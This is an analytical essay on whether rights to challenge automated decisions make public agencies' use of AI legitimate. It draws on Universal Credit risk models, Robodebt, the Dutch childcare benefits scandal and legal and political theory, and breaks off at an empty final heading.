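# Can appeal rights alone make AI decisions by public agencies legitimate?

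## How public agencies use AI to decide, and what a right to challenge contains

Automated decision-making in public administration means using software to decide, or help decide, what a person receives from the state, what they owe it and whether officials investigate them. Agencies have calculated taxes and benefits by computer for decades. More recently they have added models trained on past cases to select whom to check, and they are starting to use language models, the technology behind chatbots, to draft and summarise text. The usual safeguard is contestability, the rights and procedures that let an affected person challenge a decision and have it changed.

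Governments rely heavily on the right to challenge AI decisions as a safeguard. If people can get reasons, appeal and ask a human to review the case, it seems to matter less that a machine made the initial assessment. Whether that is true depends on what the software does at each step of a case and on what a right to challenge must include to be worth having.

### One claim, step by step

Universal Credit, the main British benefit for working-age people on low incomes, is a convenient example because the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) and its auditors have published a good deal about it. DWP spent about £79 billion on it in 2025-26, out of £311 billion on all benefits and pensions, according to the *Report on Accounts* (2026) by the National Audit Office, which audits government spending for Parliament.

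Suppose a woman loses her job and claims benefits. She enters details of her rent, savings, household and earnings, and software compares her answers with other records, such as payroll data from the tax authority. This is called data matching. *Digital and data challenges could hamper DWP's fraud strategy, NAO warns*, in Civil Service World, reports that systems at the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) accept the same address in several formats, which makes it harder to link two records for one claimant. When records disagree, the system raises an alert that someone has to work through. According to the summary in Beyond the Vote's *Committee oral evidence* (2026), DWP's most senior official told a parliamentary committee in January 2026 that extra funding now lets staff process every tax-data alert on Carer's Allowance, a benefit for unpaid carers. This implies that staff used to leave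 some alerts unprocessed.

The next step is choosing which cases to check. If the woman cannot wait for her first payment, she can ask for an advance. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) paid 1.4 million advances in 2024-25, worth £0.8 billion, according to *Universal Credit Advances Model*, its fairness assessment of the software that screens requests. That software is a risk model, a program that scores people or claims so that staff know which to check. It estimates the probability that her request is fraudulent, and requests above a threshold go to DWP staff, according to *Good decision making AI ADM in welfare benefits* in the barristers' magazine *Counsel*.

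*DWP: Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), an official transparency record from the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), describes what happens after the model sends a request for review. An employee reviews the available information and approves or declines the request. DWP mixes the high-risk requests with a random control group, and it doesn't tell the employee the score or that a model sent the case. DWP cites human bias as the reason. The design should at least limit automation bias, people's tendency to follow a computer's output even when other evidence contradicts it.

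DWP also states that there is "no automated decision making" here. That seems right for refusals of flagged requests, but in the same record DWP compares waiting times with those for requests "approved automatically". If an automated decision is one whose outcome software sets, then these approvals, which are quicker than the refusals, are automated decisions.

DWP reports that the model is about three times better at finding fraud risk than random selection. That ratio alone doesn't show how many honest people the model stops. For example, if one in 50 randomly selected requests were fraudulent, about three in 50 flagged requests would be, and the other 47 would come from honest claimants who had to wait for a check. DWP withholds the number of requests the model flags. The median delay for flagged requests that staff go on to approve is one day.

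The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) continues to check Universal Credit claims after the first award. By March 2025, about 6,000 staff had reviewed 1.15 million existing claims under its Targeted Case Review programme, according to the National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*. Estimated savings were 11% higher than expected, but reviewers found a smaller share of incorrect claims than DWP had expected. DWP is now testing an AI model that picks claims for review, while staff make all decisions, as IBTimes UK reported in *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026).

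A month before that report, a member of parliament had asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation, how many of those referrals officials upheld, and how the rates differed by protected characteristic, such as race or disability. The minister replied, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), that DWP does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", and gave none of the figures requested. The reply is compatible with the test because a review is different from a fraud investigation, though this depends heavily on the word "directly".

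Software then takes the earnings that employers report, applies the rates and deductions in the regulations and calculates a monthly figure, normally without anyone checking it. Across all benefits, DWP estimates that official error, meaning mistakes by public bodies, led to £1.1 billion of overpayments and £1.2 billion of underpayments in 2025-26. These totals include mistakes by staff as well as by software. The National Audit Office has objected since 2018-19 to how DWP classifies some errors. When a claimant misstates income from another benefit, DWP sometimes records claimant error even though its own files show the correct income. A claimant who challenges the resulting debt therefore starts with the error already recorded as theirs. For the benefits DWP measured in 2025-26, failure to take account of income from other benefits led to an estimated £62 million of overpayments.

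The outcome is an award, a refusal, a reduction or a debt. Software usually notifies the claimant too, through a message in their online account, and DWP can recover what it thinks it overpaid by deducting it from later payments. In these last steps, a person often gets involved only if the claimant objects.

### Fixed rules, risk models and language models

The calculation in this example follows fixed rules. A programmer writes down what to do with each input, the same inputs always give the same result, and a lawyer can check the code against the statute.

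A statistical procedure, rather than a person, produces a risk model's rule by finding patterns in old cases, which the model then applies to new ones. DWP trained the Advances model on the outcomes of earlier requests, so what staff once treated as fraud influences whom the model flags today. DWP retrains it if performance drops significantly or if a fairness assessment finds statistical disparities between groups. The Department for Work and Pensions' *DWP: Urgent Journal Messages* describes another learned model, which predicts from the words in a claimant's message whether somebody may be at risk of harm, so that staff can answer urgent messages first.

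Language models produce text that an official then reads or sends. Summarisation and chatbots are among the common uses of AI in the American federal government, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). In Britain, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses AI to write staff training materials and to help keep child maintenance payments moving, according to the National Audit Office's *DWP's approach to innovation* (2026). *DWP benefits AI tool wins Civil Service innovation challenge* (Horton, 2026) reports that a proposed assistant to help caseworkers make faster and more accurate benefit decisions won £50,000 of technical support in a civil service competition in May. These tools leave the decision to a human, but if a summary omits a doctor's letter, the official may decide without knowing the letter exists, and there is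 no score or rule for anyone to inspect afterwards.

Several of the best-known failures came from simple calculations, rules or guidance rather than advanced AI. Australia's Robodebt scheme spread a person's yearly income evenly over fortnights and treated the gap between that average and the person's own reports as evidence of debt. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, a learned risk model helped choose whom to check, but an all-or-nothing rule ruined families by leading officials to reclaim the entire benefit over small faults. Failures can also occur without software, as when DWP's staff guidance on fluctuating earnings in Carer's Allowance was wrong from 2015. DWP's top official apologised for the error at the January hearing that Beyond the Vote summarised.

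All three are cases of systemic error, meaning one mistake in a rule, a model or its data that makes many decisions wrong in the same way. They bear on AI because agencies fit learned models into the same chain, where one fault can affect everyone and each person has to find it alone. These errors may even be easier to challenge than those of learned models. A claimant's lawyer who obtains the averaging formula can show on one sheet of paper why it fails. But if a risk model wrongly flags one group more often than another, the error is visible only across thousands of cases, which no single claimant has.

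### How far agencies rely on such systems in 2026

Official inventories give a rough idea of how much public agencies use AI. US federal agencies listed 3,611 AI uses for 2025, of which 1,818 were in operation or on trial, according to Global Government Forum. It puts the rise over 2024 at 105%, based on a 2024 total of 1,757. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts the rise at 69%, which implies a 2024 total of about 2,130. Some of the growth probably reflects clearer reporting instructions. At the Social Security Administration, which pays pensions and disability benefits, 17 uses (52% of its list) support service delivery and benefits processing.

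Agencies classed 445 of the federal uses as high-impact, up from 351 in the nearest equivalent category a year earlier, but the definition changed in between. The Biden administration counted systems that "control or significantly influence" outcomes, while the Trump administration counts those that serve as "the principal basis" for them. Brookings could match just over 1,000 uses across the two years and found that agencies had downgraded 32 of them. In more than half of those cases, the agencies' reason was that the system was not the principal basis of a decision. Software that selects people for checks can easily fall outside this test, because someone else makes the final decision. More than 85% of the high-impact systems in operation lacked some of the required information on safeguards (testing, impact assessment, monitoring and appeals).

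The Dutch government keeps a public register of algorithms, a term that covers simple rules as well as AI. On 5 June 2026 the Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026) showed 1,450 published descriptions, up from 1,034 the previous July. It classed 41 as high-risk AI systems and 653 as "impactful algorithms". These figures are an undercount, partly because dozens of municipalities had not joined. According to a 2025 letter to parliament on Officiële Bekendmakingen, the official publications site, the tax authority had identified 84 impactful algorithms but published only 35 entries, and the agency that pays childcare benefit was due to follow in 2026. In a later letter on the same site, a minister told parliament that a legal duty to register is not yet appropriate.

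Britain's central register is much smaller. It held 59 records in May 2025, 53 of them added in the previous twelve months after publication became mandatory for central government, according to Data in government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025). In the summer of 2025 a minister said that the Advances model was the only machine learning model DWP ran at scale, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Social Security Benefits*.

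These counts of systems are a poor guide to how many people the systems affect. One entry may be a chatbot for office staff and the next a model that scores requests from a large share of a country's new claimants. The inventories do support the more modest conclusion that agencies in all three countries report more such systems each year, that benefits offices are among the users, and that published information is most limited on safeguards.

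### The five parts of a right to challenge

A formal right of appeal is only one part of contestability. To challenge a decision effectively, a person also needs notice, reasons, a usable way to appeal, a reviewer with the power to change the outcome, and a remedy.

Notice means that the person learns of the decision, and ideally of the software's part in it, in time to act. The claimant whose advance DWP declines will learn of the refusal, but not necessarily that a model flagged her. The employee who refused her could not tell her, because DWP hides the flag from its staff too. Hiding it protects her from a biased reviewer, but also keeps it from the people best placed to question it. Public registers can fill part of the gap. Struycken, then the Dutch state secretary for justice, told parliament that publication in the country's register is an essential part of citizens' legal protection,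 though people can learn from an entry only that a system exists, not that it was used on them.

Reasons have to be specific enough to argue with. A claimant told "Your earnings were too high" can respond with a payslip if the notice also states which earnings and which month. This is harder when a risk model is involved. DWP withholds the Advances model's architecture and the details of its training data under an exemption in freedom of information law. Its reason, that fraudsters would study them, is understandable, but withholding them also prevents honest claimants from studying them.

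People must be able to use the appeal route despite deadlines, costs, language barriers and the stress of losing an income. Open State Foundation's *Algoritmetransparantie 5 sterrenmodel samenvatting* (2024) gives the example of a Mr de Blauw, who wants to object to the official valuation of his flat because similar flats in his building are valued lower. He has the right to object, but the municipality's digital platform keeps redirecting him and he cannot reach a human being.

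The appeal route must end with human review by someone who has the formal authority, time and evidence to override the system, which means replacing its output with another outcome. A reviewer who can only confirm that the software ran correctly will uphold its output even when the rule it applied is wrong. For the Advances model, the department states that payment decisions "can be appealed as standard", with no separate process for the model. Claimants can therefore appeal a refusal, but they have no separate forum for challenging whether the model should have flagged the request.

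Finally, a remedy puts the person back where they should have been, by making the payment, cancelling the debt or returning the deductions. That is enough for a one-off error, but after a systemic error it does not help the people who did not appeal unless the agency also corrects the rule and reopens their cases.

### Two senses of legitimacy and three sources

"Legitimate" has two senses. An authority has normative legitimacy if it has a good claim to decide and to be obeyed, and perceived legitimacy if people accept it and its decisions. It can have one without the other: many Australians paid Robodebt demands that had no basis in law, and people may distrust a system that treats them correctly. Politicians tend to worry about perceived legitimacy. *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) quotes Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, who chairs the House of Commons committee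 on public spending, on DWP's fraud models: "Without the public's trust, government is doomed to fail in this area". The need for trust is a reason to be open with people, but a survey showing high trust would not prove that the decisions were rightful.

Political scientists usually trace legitimacy to input, output and throughput. Fritz Scharpf distinguished the first two, and Vivien Schmidt added the third in her work on the European Union. Input legitimacy depends on who authorised the decision. Parliament votes on benefit rules and voters can remove the government that proposed them, so a calculation that follows the statute has some input legitimacy. The threshold at which a risk model flags a claim has less, because officials set it and voters may never hear of it.

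Throughput is about how the agency reached the decision: whether it was open, applied its rules consistently and listened to the person concerned. Output is about how good the results are. DWP defends its Advances model largely on output, pointing to savings and to the model's part in more than halving estimated advances fraud. The billion-pound errors in both directions are also evidence about output, and they count against the department.

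Contestability is mainly a matter of throughput. It also improves output when appeals correct mistakes, though only for people who appeal or whose cases the agency reopens. It does little for input, because an appeal body normally asks whether officials applied a rule properly and has no mandate to decide whether the public wanted the rule. Philosophers and lawyers dispute the sufficiency claim, which is that an agency's automated decisions are legitimate if the people affected can effectively contest each one. This claim holds in the normative sense only if a good procedure for individual cases makes up for whatever is missing in how the agency got its authority and in how well the system works for everybody else.

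## The argument that a right to challenge is enough, and the arguments against it

Few scholars defend outright the claim that a right to challenge is enough. Officials more often assume it without saying so in replies to criticism, such as DWP's assurance that claimants can appeal decisions on advances "as standard". The claim has a strong and a weak form, and an objection that refutes the strong form may not refute the weak one.

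In the strong form of the argument, an agency has a good claim to decide and to be obeyed if everyone affected by its automated decisions can effectively challenge the decisions about them, regardless of who approved the scheme or how officials chose the software. In the weak form, the right to challenge is enough once a valid law authorises the scheme. The legislature gives the agency its authority, and challenges keep the agency within it.

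Suppose an agency cuts payments on the advice of a model that no law provides for, but gives everyone a prompt and fair hearing. Under the strong form of the argument, its decisions are legitimate. That is hard to accept, because a claimant could win her money back and still object that nobody gave the agency the power to take it. The weak form avoids this problem and is probably closer to what ministers have in mind.

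In both forms, a right of appeal is supposed to legitimise even the decisions that nobody appeals, because what matters is that people can appeal. Both forms also treat decisions one at a time. Several objections start from one of these two features.

### Why a right to challenge might be enough

The best philosophical support for the claim comes from Philip Pettit's 1997 book *Republicanism*. Pettit belongs to the republican tradition in political philosophy, which understands freedom as independence from the arbitrary power of others. He calls such power domination. A slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could turn cruel without having to answer for it. A claimant is in a similar but much milder position if an official can stop her benefit at will, even if the official is always fair. Once she can challenge the decision before somebody independent, with a real prospect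 of winning, the official no longer has that kind of power, and the agency can refuse her claim without dominating her.

Pettit (2004), in *Depoliticizing Democracy*, compares citizens to newspaper editors. Elected representatives write the laws and policies, and citizens should be able to have them changed. Editors control what appears in three ways. They sometimes reject or amend an article (interventional control). Writers also censor themselves because they expect objections (inhibitory control). And editors share responsibility for the articles they leave alone, since they could have stepped in (virtual control).

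The claim that a right of appeal is enough depends on virtual control, which explains how the right could justify decisions that people never appeal. But Pettit adds in a footnote that people have control without intervening only if the government would have acted differently had their views been different. A claimant who accepts a correct award meets this condition if she would have appealed against a wrong one, but a claimant who never learns that her award is wrong, or who gives up on a broken website, does not. Neither files an appeal, so the agency's appeal statistics can't distinguish between them.

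Pettit himself does not think contestation is enough. It guards against policies that serve only a majority or a group of insiders, but it is much less useful when a government overlooks something the public has good reason to want. He relies on elections to address such oversights, since candidates compete to propose what the government has missed. An agency might, for example, overlook underpaid claimants by building a model to find only overpaid ones. Claimants would receive no decision about the missing model, so they would have nothing to appeal against.

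Pettit also wants arrangements that make challenges less necessary, since contesting decisions one by one is a burden. These include constitutional limits, consultation before a law takes effect, and officials such as auditors and statisticians who are independent of politicians. The tribunals and ombudsmen who hear challenges must be separate from the elected bodies that made the rules. His theory therefore supports contestability as a necessary part of legitimate government. It does not support the strong form, and even the weak form leaves out the consultation and auditors he wants.

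In *Legitimacy—not Justice—and the Case for Judicial Review*, Hickey uses republican ideas to answer the complaint that supporters of judicial review simply think judges know best. If an appeal is valuable because it makes power answerable, a claimant has a reason to want one against an automated decision even when the software is more accurate than the tribunal.

American administrative lawyers offer more practical support. Coglianese and Lehr (2017), in *Adjudicating by Algorithm, Regulating by Robot*, argue that government use of AI fits well within existing legal frameworks. In *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance* (2018), they make the same argument about the legal requirement that agencies explain themselves. Ferrari Zumbini's comparative study, *Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process*, supports them on one point. Drawing on reports from countries including Italy, Estonia,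 China and the United States, it found no legal system that exempts machine-made decisions from judicial review.

But a practice can be lawful and reviewable without being legitimate, and these lawyers do not rest their case on appeals alone. In a summary of their longer article, *Regulating by Robot*, Coglianese and Lehr promise gains in accuracy and fairness only if agencies use machine learning sensibly, and they want officials to keep ways of engaging empathically with the public. In a 2021 essay, Coglianese warns that an automated state might be smarter and more accountable but less empathetic. A claimant could have an effective right of appeal against such a state and never speak to a person until she used it.

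### Errors in the system

Danielle Citron, an American law professor, argued in 2008 that agencies had automated faster than their procedures could adapt. One of her examples, retold in *The Automated Administrative State* (Calo and Citron, 2021), is Colorado's computer system for managing benefits. It applied more than 900 rules that had never gone through the public consultation American agencies normally hold before making rules. Some of these rules were legally wrong. For example, the system ended breast cancer patients' health coverage based on income and asset limits that neither federal nor state law authorised. In Citron's view, programmers who make such mistakes are in effect making rules without the power to do so.

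Citron called her remedy "technological due process". Part of it concerns how courts weigh the cost of safeguards. Under the test in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 Supreme Court case about disability benefits, a court balances three things: what the individual stands to lose, how far an extra safeguard would reduce the risk of error, and what it would cost the government. She objected that the test rests on the assumption that safeguards are cheap in one case and expensive across the whole system. The opposite is true of checking software thoroughly, which is expensive at the start but benefits everyone whose case the software handles.

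Suppose a wrong income limit would cut off 10,000 people, a hearing costs $400, and a proper review of the code costs $500,000. If one claimant asked a court to order the review, it would look far too expensive compared with her $400 hearing. But the review would cost $50 for each person the error would affect. Hearings for all of them would cost $4 million, and each person would have to request one.

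Someone who thinks a right to challenge is enough can answer that the right should begin before a system is in use. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) describes a proposal by the legal scholar Marco Almada to let people contest the assumptions and design choices behind a system at every stage of its development. This would help, but few people will dispute a design before they know it will affect them. Testing before launch also protects people who never challenge anything. If an agency's legitimacy depends partly on such testing, even very generous individual rights to challenge are not enough.

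Jerry Mashaw, a scholar of American social security, made a broader version of this point in a 1974 article, *The Management Side of Due Process*, and later in his book *Bureaucratic Justice*. He argued that accuracy in mass benefit programmes depends more on how an agency trains, supervises and checks its staff than on hearings afterwards. People who appeal are an unrepresentative minority, and the agency may learn nothing about other cases from a reversal in one.

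Appeals are also one-sided, because people rarely complain about an error in their favour until the agency asks for the money back. If an office decides 100,000 claims a year and gets 5% of them wrong, a random check of 1,000 files would find about 50 errors, both for and against claimants, and give a fair estimate of the total. Fifty successful appeals would show only that there were at least 50 errors. Haim (2024), in *The Administrative State and Artificial Intelligence*, applies this concern to AI and calls for an "internal law" of administrative algorithms, meaning an agency's own rules for running them.

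The usual reply is that appeals improve management, because one test case can settle the law for thousands of people and a sensible agency treats a run of lost appeals as a warning. Appeals do have this effect when an agency collects the results, passes them to whoever maintains the software and accepts rulings against it. Whether agencies do this is an empirical question, and a right of appeal doesn't guarantee it. Mashaw's argument therefore still leaves a role for contestability, though a smaller one, in catching the individual mistakes that good management misses.

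### Expertise, understanding and hidden choices

Calo and Citron go further than Citron did alone, arguing that even if individual procedures were completely repaired, there would still be a problem with the agency's authority. On the standard American account, Congress may hand power to agencies because they have expertise and can adapt to a complicated world. An agency that buys software it doesn't understand gives up both, and they suggest that Congress might then as well hire the software company itself.

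Their main example is Arkansas, which in 2016 replaced nurses' home visits with an algorithm that set how much care disabled residents received. The algorithm cut an amputee's care because he had no "foot problems". In court, officials admitted that they did not know how the system worked, and the agency and its partners conceded that they had missed the errors the claimants' side found. A federal court stopped the agency from using the algorithm. The case showed that the agency no longer had the knowledge that justified giving it the decision, although one could also see the case as a success for contestability, since people challenged the system and won.

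Coglianese and Lai give a partial answer in *Assessing Automated Administration*, where they point out that human administration has well-documented errors and biases of its own. Coglianese adds that algorithms may be more faithful agents of democratic institutions than people are, because a model needs an exact objective, whereas thousands of officials can each drift from theirs. This is a fair reply to anyone who compares software with an ideal nurse. It is a weaker reply about Arkansas, where the problem was that nobody in charge could tell whether the software was following the objective.

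Calo and Citron acknowledge that their examples come from lawsuits, so they may be unusually bad, and that most involve state agencies, while the theory of delegation is mainly about federal ones. They also accept that officials could in principle become experts in their own systems, though two decades of experience make them doubtful. The objection seems strongest where the law had relied on an official's judgement, as in assessing care needs. It is weaker for the monthly Universal Credit calculation, where the regulations leave little to judge.

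Legitimacy may also not depend on expertise. Stone and Mittelstadt argue in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* that much writing on automated decisions confuses legitimacy with public acceptance, or with other values such as accuracy and expertise. They judge legitimacy instead by consent, public reason and democratic authorisation. Calo and Citron's argument can still be made in a narrower form. The legislature gave the decision to an agency that employed nurses, and it is doubtful that this permission covers a formula the agency cannot explain. This is a problem for the weak form of the sufficiency claim, because the law that authorises a scheme may not authorise the way software carries it out.

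Ferrari Zumbini explains that when an algorithm ranks patients on a waiting list, someone has to fix the weight of age and of severity in advance for everybody. The algorithm's designers then exercise the discretion that a doctor or official used to exercise in each case. If a public body hands this work to a contractor and accepts the single answer that comes back, a technician may have made a political choice without anyone noticing. A patient can appeal against her place on the list, but a reviewer who applies the same weights will give her the same place.

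The legal philosopher John Danaher raises a related worry about understanding. In his 2016 article *The Threat of Algocracy*, he uses "algocracy" for government in which algorithms structure and constrain what people do. He assumes that legitimate procedures must not only produce good results but also let people take part in public decisions and understand them. As systems become more complex, they may produce better results but leave less room for participation and understanding, forcing people to choose between better outcomes and procedures they can follow. Danaher considers both resisting such systems and adapting to them, and is not confident that either will work.

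Most people have never understood how a central bank sets interest rates or how an actuary prices a pension, and it would be odd to call all such decisions illegitimate. Perhaps it is enough that some people understand the system and that everyone else can call on them. That defence works only if those experts exist, are independent of the agency and have access to the model. It also makes contestability collective, since individuals can no longer contest a decision alone.

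### Whether the second look should be human

Aziz Huq, an American constitutional lawyer, doubts the usual assumption that a fair appeal must end with a person. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), he argues that the case for such a right is weaker than it first appears, because human reasoning is often opaque too, and humans can be less accurate and more biased than a good model. He would prefer a right to a well-calibrated machine decision, meaning one from a system built and tested to respect due process, privacy and equality.

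A government cannot assume that adding a human reviewer makes decisions more accurate. Suppose 100 people appeal and the original decision was wrong for 20 of them. A reviewer who corrects 12 of those errors but mistakenly reverses 16 of the 80 correct decisions leaves 24 people with a wrong result, four more than before. A government might accept this if the new errors favour claimants, since an undeserved payment usually does less harm than an undeserved refusal.

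Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban defend a right to contest AI. Their position is compatible with some of Huq's doubts, because a person can have this right even if a machine makes the first decision. According to the summary of their 2021 article in *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice*, they see contestation as a way to protect fairness, justice and consistency, and to make both the system and its results more legitimate. It should include meaningful notice, an explanation, a chance for human review and a way to correct wrong outcomes.

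They classify such rights in two ways. First, the law can set details in advance, such as deadlines for the complaint and the reply, or it can declare a right to contest and let others work out the details. Second, it can regulate only the procedure, or it can also specify grounds on which a person is entitled to win. The second distinction matters more to whether a right to challenge is enough. An agency can satisfy a purely procedural right by reviewing a case on time and applying the same bad rule again, but if the law recognizes grounds such as discrimination or lack of legal authority, the claimant can challenge the rule itself.

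Huq's alternative also needs some form of contestation. If people have a right to a well-calibrated system, somebody must be able to complain that the system is badly calibrated. As with a biased risk model, one claimant can't show this from her own file. A proposal reported in *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* would help by making the system's operator prove that its decision was fair.

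### Contestation as one of three principles

In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) gives contestation an essential but limited role. He proposes three principles for perceived legitimacy. Integration means that institutions a community already recognises, such as a legislature, should make the rules for AI. Familiarity means presenting rules and reasons in forms people know and can learn to use. Contestation means a credible review, with an accessible way to complain, an impartial reviewer and a remedy.

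His version of contestation is demanding. Silence from the agency should not count as a refusal, reviewers need guaranteed access to the record, and a public register should list appeals, their outcomes and any rule changes that followed. Even so, he does not expect contestation to replace the other two principles. His example is Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's decisions to remove posts. The board can help justify how Meta moderates content, but it cannot justify Meta having so much power over public speech.

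Public agencies start from a better position than Meta because a legislature created them. The comparison still weakens the strong form of the sufficiency claim, which holds that an appeals body can make up for missing authority. How much it does so depends on which sense of legitimacy is meant. Abiri cites survey research in China which found that orderly legal form, even without independent courts or guarantees of rights, raised the perceived legitimacy of even online censorship. If so, an appeals process could also lead people to accept a scheme that does not deserve it. Abiri warns against procedures that are only theatre.

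### Five conditions for the claim to be true

Taken together, these arguments suggest what would have to be the case for a right to challenge to make an agency's automated decisions legitimate.

1. **People learn of the error.** For years the US government would not tell travellers whether they were on its No-Fly List, although crude name-matching had caught thousands of people, including toddlers.
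2. **They can appeal.** If the route is unusable, a claimant's silence is no sign of the virtual control that Pettit describes.
3. **The reviewer can see and correct the error.** In Arkansas, a reviewer who relied on the agency's own knowledge of the system would probably have found nothing.
4. **The correction reaches everyone in the same position.** That includes people who never complained.
5. **The rule itself had authority.** A valid law must cover what the software actually does, which is more than a general power to run the programme. Colorado's agency could lawfully administer health coverage, but not with income limits that no law contained.

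Ferrari Zumbini also lists five factors, but hers concern whether an appeal is effective: awareness of the algorithm, access to information, competent judges, suitable rules of evidence and adequate remedies. They overlap mostly with the need to learn of the error and to have a reviewer who can correct it. She adds that people should be able to challenge the algorithm as well as the decision, which would make a wider correction easier to obtain.

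The requirement that corrections reach everyone is the most open to dispute. Legal systems set time limits on appeals because decisions have to become final at some point, and a person who had a fair chance to object may have to live with the result. That is reasonable for an isolated mistake, but much harder to defend when an agency learns from one claimant's appeal that its calculation is unlawful and continues to collect debts calculated the same way from other people. Their right to appeal does not justify the agency keeping money it knows it isn't owed.

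This requirement also matters most in practice, because losses at the earlier steps multiply. Suppose a faulty rule harms 100 people, 60 of them realise something is wrong, 30% of those appeal, and the reviewer corrects the decision in half of the appeals. Each rate might look tolerable to the official responsible for it, but only 18 people appeal and nine get the right result. The other 91 depend on what the agency does next.

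## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal: courts that upheld the wrong decisions

Dutch parents had most of what a right to challenge should include. They could object to a decision about their childcare benefit, take the tax authority to a district court, and appeal from there to the Council of State (Raad van State), the highest court for disputes over this benefit. For years the Council's judges approved even the harshest decisions. In the official progress report, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen*, the state secretary in charge of redress counted 43,753 parents as victims at the end of 2025 (Palmen, 2026).

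### The benefit and the all-or-nothing rule

Parents in the Netherlands pay a childcare centre or childminding agency, and the state covers part of the hourly price, from about a third for high earners to 96% for those on the lowest incomes, with the parent owing the rest. Nobody knows a family's exact income and childcare hours until the year is over, so the tax authority paid monthly advances based on an estimate and settled the difference afterwards.

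The trouble arose because the authority took the law to mean that a parent who could not prove she had paid the full cost of childcare, including her own share, had no right to any benefit for that year. Article 26 of the 2005 act on means-tested benefits then made her liable for the amount to be recovered "in its entirety". The act had no hardship clause for cases where this was unreasonable.

For example, a mother with childcare costs of €12,000 a year who qualified for 90% would receive €10,800 in advances and have to pay the other €1,200 herself. If she could afford only €900, she and the state would together have paid €11,700. Her benefit on that sum would be €10,530, so she should return €270. Under the all-or-nothing rule, she would owe the whole €10,800, which is 36 times the €300 she had failed to pay. She would already have spent the money on care her child really received. If this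 happened three years in a row, she would owe €32,400.

A missing signature or an unreported change in income could have the same effect. Poor families could lose the most because the state had paid the largest share of their childcare costs. A high earner with the same childcare bill, whose benefit covered a third of it, would have been told to repay €4,000.

Some parents didn't know that the law required them to pay part of the childminding fee. De Appelbloesem, a childminding agency in Beilen, gave formal contracts to grandparents and other informal babysitters and did not tell its clients about this requirement. Investigators raided the agency in 2009 and its director went to prison, but the tax authority still made the parents repay the money the agency had received in their names. Parliament voted in 2010 to recover such money from fraudulent agencies instead. The minister replied that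 the law did not allow this and that parents could sue their agency.

### What the risk model scored

In 2013 the broadcaster RTL Nieuws revealed that a gang had helped Bulgarian migrants register briefly at Dutch addresses and collect allowances. The sums were modest, about €4 million over six years, but parliament demanded stricter fraud prevention. That same year the tax authority began using a risk model for childcare benefit.

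Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines* describes the model, which learned from earlier applications that staff had judged correct or incorrect. It scored each new application or change by how likely it was to contain errors or fraud, and an official manually checked those with the highest scores. One input was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, although entitlement does not depend on it. A foreign parent needs lawful residence, which the authority could have looked up directly. The newspaper *Trouw* reported that a low income also raised the score.

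Officials knew that the system had picked an application but, according to Amnesty, were not told why. An official who receives a high-risk file without an explanation will probably look for a fault, and the rules were so strict that there often was one. Parents knew even less. Their payments might stop, and they would get a letter that asked for contracts, invoices and bank statements but did not mention a model or a score.

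A model that keeps learning can also reinforce its own bias. If small faults are equally common among Dutch and non-Dutch parents, but officials check non-Dutch parents twice as often, the records will show faults for twice as large a share of non-Dutch parents. A model trained carelessly on those records will treat non-Dutch nationality as a warning sign.

The Dutch Data Protection Authority concluded in July 2020 that the use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, and in December 2021 it imposed a fine of €2.75 million. The fine also covered the use of nationality in the search for organised fraud and the storage of data on Dutch citizens' second nationality. The tax authority should have deleted the second-nationality data in 2014 but still held it on 1.4 million people in May 2018. It stopped using nationality to score risk in October 2018 and abandoned the model in 2020.

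A parent's appeal was unlikely to produce any of these findings. She could argue that she had paid her contribution, but she did not know about the score. Even if she had known, the court had to decide whether she was entitled to the money, and a biased selection did not affect her entitlement.

### How much of the harm came from the model

The tax authority used the model only to select whom to check, and many families came under suspicion without it. In 2013 the authority set up a team, known by its Dutch initials CAF, to find childcare agencies that helped clients commit fraud. The team investigated whole agencies and treated their clients as a group. It assumed that 80% of the clients were fraudulent and 20% innocent, though the authority had no figures to support this.

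Its best-known target was Dadim, a childminding agency in Eindhoven. The local government had received tips about Dadim in 2011. In 2012 a judge found no fraud, and visits to sixteen childminders in November 2013 produced no evidence either. In April 2014 the tax authority nevertheless classified 317 of the agency's clients as fraudsters, almost all of whom had dual nationality. By one estimate, the team's investigations harmed about 2,200 families in this way.

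A third source of harm was the label "intent or gross negligence", which officials attached to parents they considered seriously at fault. Parents with this label could not get a payment plan based on what they could afford. If the mother in the example could spare €60 a month, she would have repaid €1,440 over two years under such a plan, and the rest would not have been collected. With the label, she remained liable for all €10,800. A 2016 internal memo recommended giving the label automatically to anyone with a childcare benefit debt above €3,000, though the government later said it was unclear whether staff had done so.

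The tax authority also kept a separate blacklist of suspected fraudsters, the Fraude Signalering Voorziening, with more than 270,000 people on it. The Data Protection Authority fined it another €3.7 million for that list in April 2022. A month later the government acknowledged that there had been institutional racism at the tax authority.

Accounts differ on how much each cause is to blame. Amnesty treats the model as a main cause because its design made the selection of families to check discriminatory. The parliamentary committee that reported in 2020 focused mainly on the strict law, the group investigations and the courts. De Appelbloesem's clients faced demands for full repayment before the model existed, which partly supports the committee's account. The redress figures cannot settle the dispute because they classify parents by how officials treated them, for instance with bias, undue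 harshness or a wrongful label, and do not record whether the model had selected their files.

A rough calculation suggests that the two sides are partly measuring different things. Suppose officials check two in every 100 Dutch families and four in every 100 non-Dutch families, and half of those checked have a shortfall like the mother's. The all-or-nothing rule then produces demands of €10,800 per 100 Dutch families and €21,600 per 100 non-Dutch families, compared with €270 and €540 under a proportional rule. In this example, the model doubles the demands on non-Dutch families relative to Dutch families, while the all-or-nothing rule makes the demands on both groups forty times larger than a proportional rule would. Removing nationality from the model would have spread the demands more evenly without making any of them smaller.

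### One parent's appeal, step by step

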